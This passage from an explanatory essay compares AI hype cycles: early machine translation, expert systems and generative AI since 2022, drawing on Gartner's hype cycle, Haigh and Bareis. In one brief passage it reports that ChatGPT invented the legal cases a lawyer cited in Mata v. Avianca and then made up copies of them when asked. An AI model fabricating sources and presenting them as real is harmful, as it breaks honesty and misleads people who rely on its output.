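Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from 866 search results, which included duplicates, and interpreted their rhetoric. This method can show that a theme was present, but not how common it was in the press or what readers believed afterwards. Bareis also treats hype as exaggerated by definition, so the study does not test whether each claim was exaggerated. In one of its examples, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. Scientists criticised her for hyping AI. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades,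 so for mathematics, at least, her remark was reasonable.

Thomas Haigh thinks the name "artificial intelligence" also helped. In a 2024 column for *Communications of the ACM*, he points out that the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names, but this time gave new technology an old one. People had already learned from science fiction to expect a thinking computer to be rigidly factual. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, boasts that no machine of its type has ever made a mistake. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* seems to have trusted ChatGPT in this way. When his opponents challenged the cases he had cited, he asked ChatGPT for copies, and it made those up too.

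### The disappointment of 2025

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020. By August 2024, Gartner had placed it just past the peak, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). The AAAI panel made a similar judgement in March 2025, citing a Gartner estimate from November 2024.

Some commentators thought the decline had already begun. The Los Angeles Times' *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024) argued that companies had rushed into AI for fear of missing out and then struggled to find a use for it. In *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu also saw a bubble, but expected the hype to "go on for a while".

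In August 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the trough. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that many companies' projects were stalling and that only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI. A company whose customer records are spread over five incompatible databases will struggle to use even a good chatbot, so a stalled project is weak evidence about the model's abilities.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. Sam Altman had compared talking to it to consulting an expert with a doctorate. Users soon posted its mistakes, including maps with invented place names. The software that chose between faster and more thorough versions of GPT-5 also broke on the first day, so some people got worse answers than the model could give. Many users were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model whose warmer manner they preferred, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers.

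GPT-5 was still an improvement. METR estimated at the time that it could complete half of software tasks that take an expert about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model that spring. Someone who had last used a chatbot in early 2023 would have noticed a huge difference, but regular users had already seen most of that improvement in smaller steps, and many had expected another leap.

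A week after the release, Altman told journalists that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He added that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both can be true, because people can overpay for shares in something important.

In a press release that August, Gartner (2025) put AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, at the peak of inflated expectations. Many agents are language models with extra software, so largely the same technology was at the peak under one name and in the trough under another. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker says that AI technologies are moving along the curve unusually fast, partly because of the money behind them. The hype cycle is hard to prove wrong, though, because the curve can start again whenever the industry adopts a new term.

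### What followed in 2026

The rise in FrontierMath scores and the proofs about Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP showed that the models kept improving after the disappointment. Over a billion people now use AI.

For a time, investors seemed more afraid of AI succeeding than of it failing. In February 2026 a research firm published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI agents do so much of the work that output keeps growing while consumer spending collapses. It drew millions of views and reportedly caused shares in large technology and financial companies to fall. Critics thought its economics were flawed, but investors who considered AI useless would have had no reason to sell.

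By October investment was still strong and the benefits still uneven, according to Gartner (2026). Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, though more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value or poor risk control.

That forecast is compatible with rapid growth, even though it sounds like a crash. If 100 organisations each started one project and 40 cancelled it, 60 would still have an agent, more than three times as many as the 17 in Gartner's figures.

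Generative AI therefore fits only part of Gartner's description of the trough. Many business customers were disappointed, but general interest did not fade, and leading producers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released stronger models instead of failing. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter of the AAAI report, told Gizmodo in 2025 that most of the public and most scientists underestimated the best AI systems, because perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology". The low forecasts that experts and the public made that year support his view better than the idea of a peak in 2024.

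### Three booms compared

| | 1954–1974 | Expert systems, 1980s | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Sixty Russian sentences, the perceptron, SHRDLU's blocks | MYCIN's prescriptions, XCON's savings | ChatGPT's conversations, exam scores, later proofs and software |
| Inference drawn from it | General translation and thinking machines are years away | Rules can capture any expert's knowledge | Chatbots understand, and will soon do most office jobs |
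| Who made the claims | Researchers, IBM, the US Navy, the press | Researchers with companies, sellers, governments | Company heads, investors, some researchers, the press |
| Who paid | Mostly governments | Companies, investors, governments | Mostly investors and large technology companies, with growing income from customers |
| Users | Very few outside laboratories | Staff at the companies that bought systems | More than a billion people |
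| How people checked results | Staged demonstrations, later reading tests | A few blind trials, companies' own figures | Benchmarks, daily use, automatic checks of code and proofs |
| What ended it | Critical reports and funding cuts, though the field kept growing | Upkeep costs, cheaper computers, budget cuts | Had not ended by December 2026 |

### What the booms have in common

In each boom, people saw a system succeed at something and assumed it could do much more. Haigh tested that assumption on ChatGPT in 2024 with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to show a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice is right only a third of the time.

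ChatGPT explained perfectly why switching doors helps in the Monty Hall problem. Haigh changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching would not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them. In one, the host had already opened the door with the car behind it. A person who could explain the original puzzle so well would be unlikely to make that mistake. As with the Russian sentences in the Georgetown demonstration, success on the familiar version was a poor guide to how the system would handle anything else. Later models cope better with altered puzzles, as the tests with irrelevant details found, but many still fail some of them.

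Researchers also still describe programs in terms that overstate what the programs do, a practice Drew McDermott complained about in 1976. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, points to a DeepMind paper that called a Go-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although its developers knew the game and had designed the system to play it. Thais also objects when researchers report that a model understands language when they mean that it scored well on a multiple-choice test.

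The people making the claims have usually needed money from the people they were trying to impress. Rosenblatt needed it from the Navy, Feigenbaum needed it for his companies, and today's executives need it from investors. Thais argues that funders who expect quick returns reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and how original their work is. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, hoping to use the results in its marketing.

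### What is different this time

Haigh's column contrasts twentieth-century AI research, which was mostly academic and government-funded, with today's commercial, investor-funded AI. He also notes that critics used to dismiss AI as empty hype, whereas many now complain that it is too powerful and in the wrong hands. Most of these newer critics presumably accept that the technology works.

In 1966 one committee's report was enough to stop most American spending on machine translation. No single committee could end the current boom that way, because today's chatbots have investors and customers in many countries. But investors copy one another, so many of them could still lose confidence in the same month.

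Customers are also paying far more than in the earlier booms. By the end of 2025, three leading AI companies were taking in $30.4 billion a year. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than 20 times what Japan's Fifth Generation project and America's Strategic Computing programme together spent in about a decade. A company with high sales can still lose money, but the sales do show that many people and businesses find the product worth paying for, which was never true of the perceptron or SHRDLU.

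Another difference is that neural networks have scaled up better than earlier AI methods. Haigh, who studied computer science in the early 1990s, recalls that the database methods in his classes were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, while the AI methods would have failed outside the classroom. In the 2010s, neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another.

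A proof checker also makes it harder to mistake a good performance for a real result. Visitors to the 1954 demonstration could not try their own sentences, whereas anyone with the right software can check the formal versions of the 2026 proofs. Most of what people ask chatbots cannot be checked this way, so this difference from earlier booms is much greater in mathematics and programming than in medicine or office work.

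Experts' forecasts in the earlier booms, or at least the famous ones, were mostly too optimistic. In this boom, LEAP found that AI has often improved faster than most experts expected. Haigh's column has dated in this respect, because in 2024 he thought the way language models produce text made them unlikely to come up with new ideas and insights.

### A crash, a stall and a change of mind

People who predict the end of the AI boom can mean at least three things. Share prices might crash, research might stall, or the public might lower its opinion of what AI can do. Any of these could happen without the others.

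Haigh's historical examples are about crashes. Railways transformed America in the nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many, and J. P. Morgan made a fortune by buying up struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which made networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company. Its investors were right that the internet would be important. By 2024 Cisco had higher sales and profits than in 2000, yet it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

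Research could also stall while companies prospered. If models stopped improving, firms could spend years fitting the existing ones into their work, much as DEC kept saving money with XCON after expert systems had largely stopped improving. A stall would still hurt investors who had paid for rapid progress.

Opinion can fall while the technology improves, as it did after GPT-5 was released. It can also become more accurate without falling, as when a user stops thinking of a chatbot as a database.

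These events can still cause one another. Haigh reports that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million and that developers expected the next generation to cost more than $1 billion, so a crash could leave researchers without the computers they need. But share prices alone, whether falling or at a record high, don't show whether chatbots understand more or less than people think.

### The case that the pattern is repeating

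A sceptic can accept that today's AI does useful work and still expect a bust. XCON also did useful work, but companies invested in expert systems because they assumed that one well-chosen success would spread to banks, hospitals and oil companies, and it mostly didn't. The most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics and software, where computers can check answers automatically. Assuming that AI will soon be as good at managing a building project or looking after a patient is the kind of generalisation Brooks has warned about for years.

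Investors may also expect too much even if AI spreads widely. Suppose they value shares on the assumption that AI companies will eventually earn $1 trillion a year, and the companies earn $300 billion. The technology would be an enormous success, but the shares would probably collapse. Haigh wrote in 2024 that faith in human-level AI was driving the boom and that few savings had been proven. Two years later Gartner still found the benefits uneven, so this argument has held up better than his doubts about new ideas.

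### The case that earlier winters are a poor guide

The main reply is that the earlier systems could not do the work people had promised. After 1966 American agencies lost little by dropping machine translation, because human translators were cheaper and better. A company that gave up language models today would lose tools its programmers use every day. *Beyond the AI hype*, a review by the European think tank CFG, accepts that some of the sceptics' concerns are well founded but argues that others may come from underestimating what is distinctive about current AI.

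There are also very few earlier AI booms to learn from. Haigh doubts that the first one ended in a general winter, which leaves the expert-systems boom as the only clear case of one that did. That boom depended on people writing and updating rules by hand, so its collapse is weak evidence about systems that learn from data. Lists of past failures tend to leave out technologies that people hyped and then went on to use, such as mobile phones.

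The first case is stronger on investors, who have often overpaid for technologies that later succeeded, while the second is stronger on the technology, because the models improved so much after Gartner and others thought the peak had passed. The outcome of Gartner's forecast for agents will provide some evidence by the end of 2027. The comparison with expert systems will look much more convincing than it does now if companies cancel their projects and do not try again, but less convincing if they cancel them and buy newer agents.
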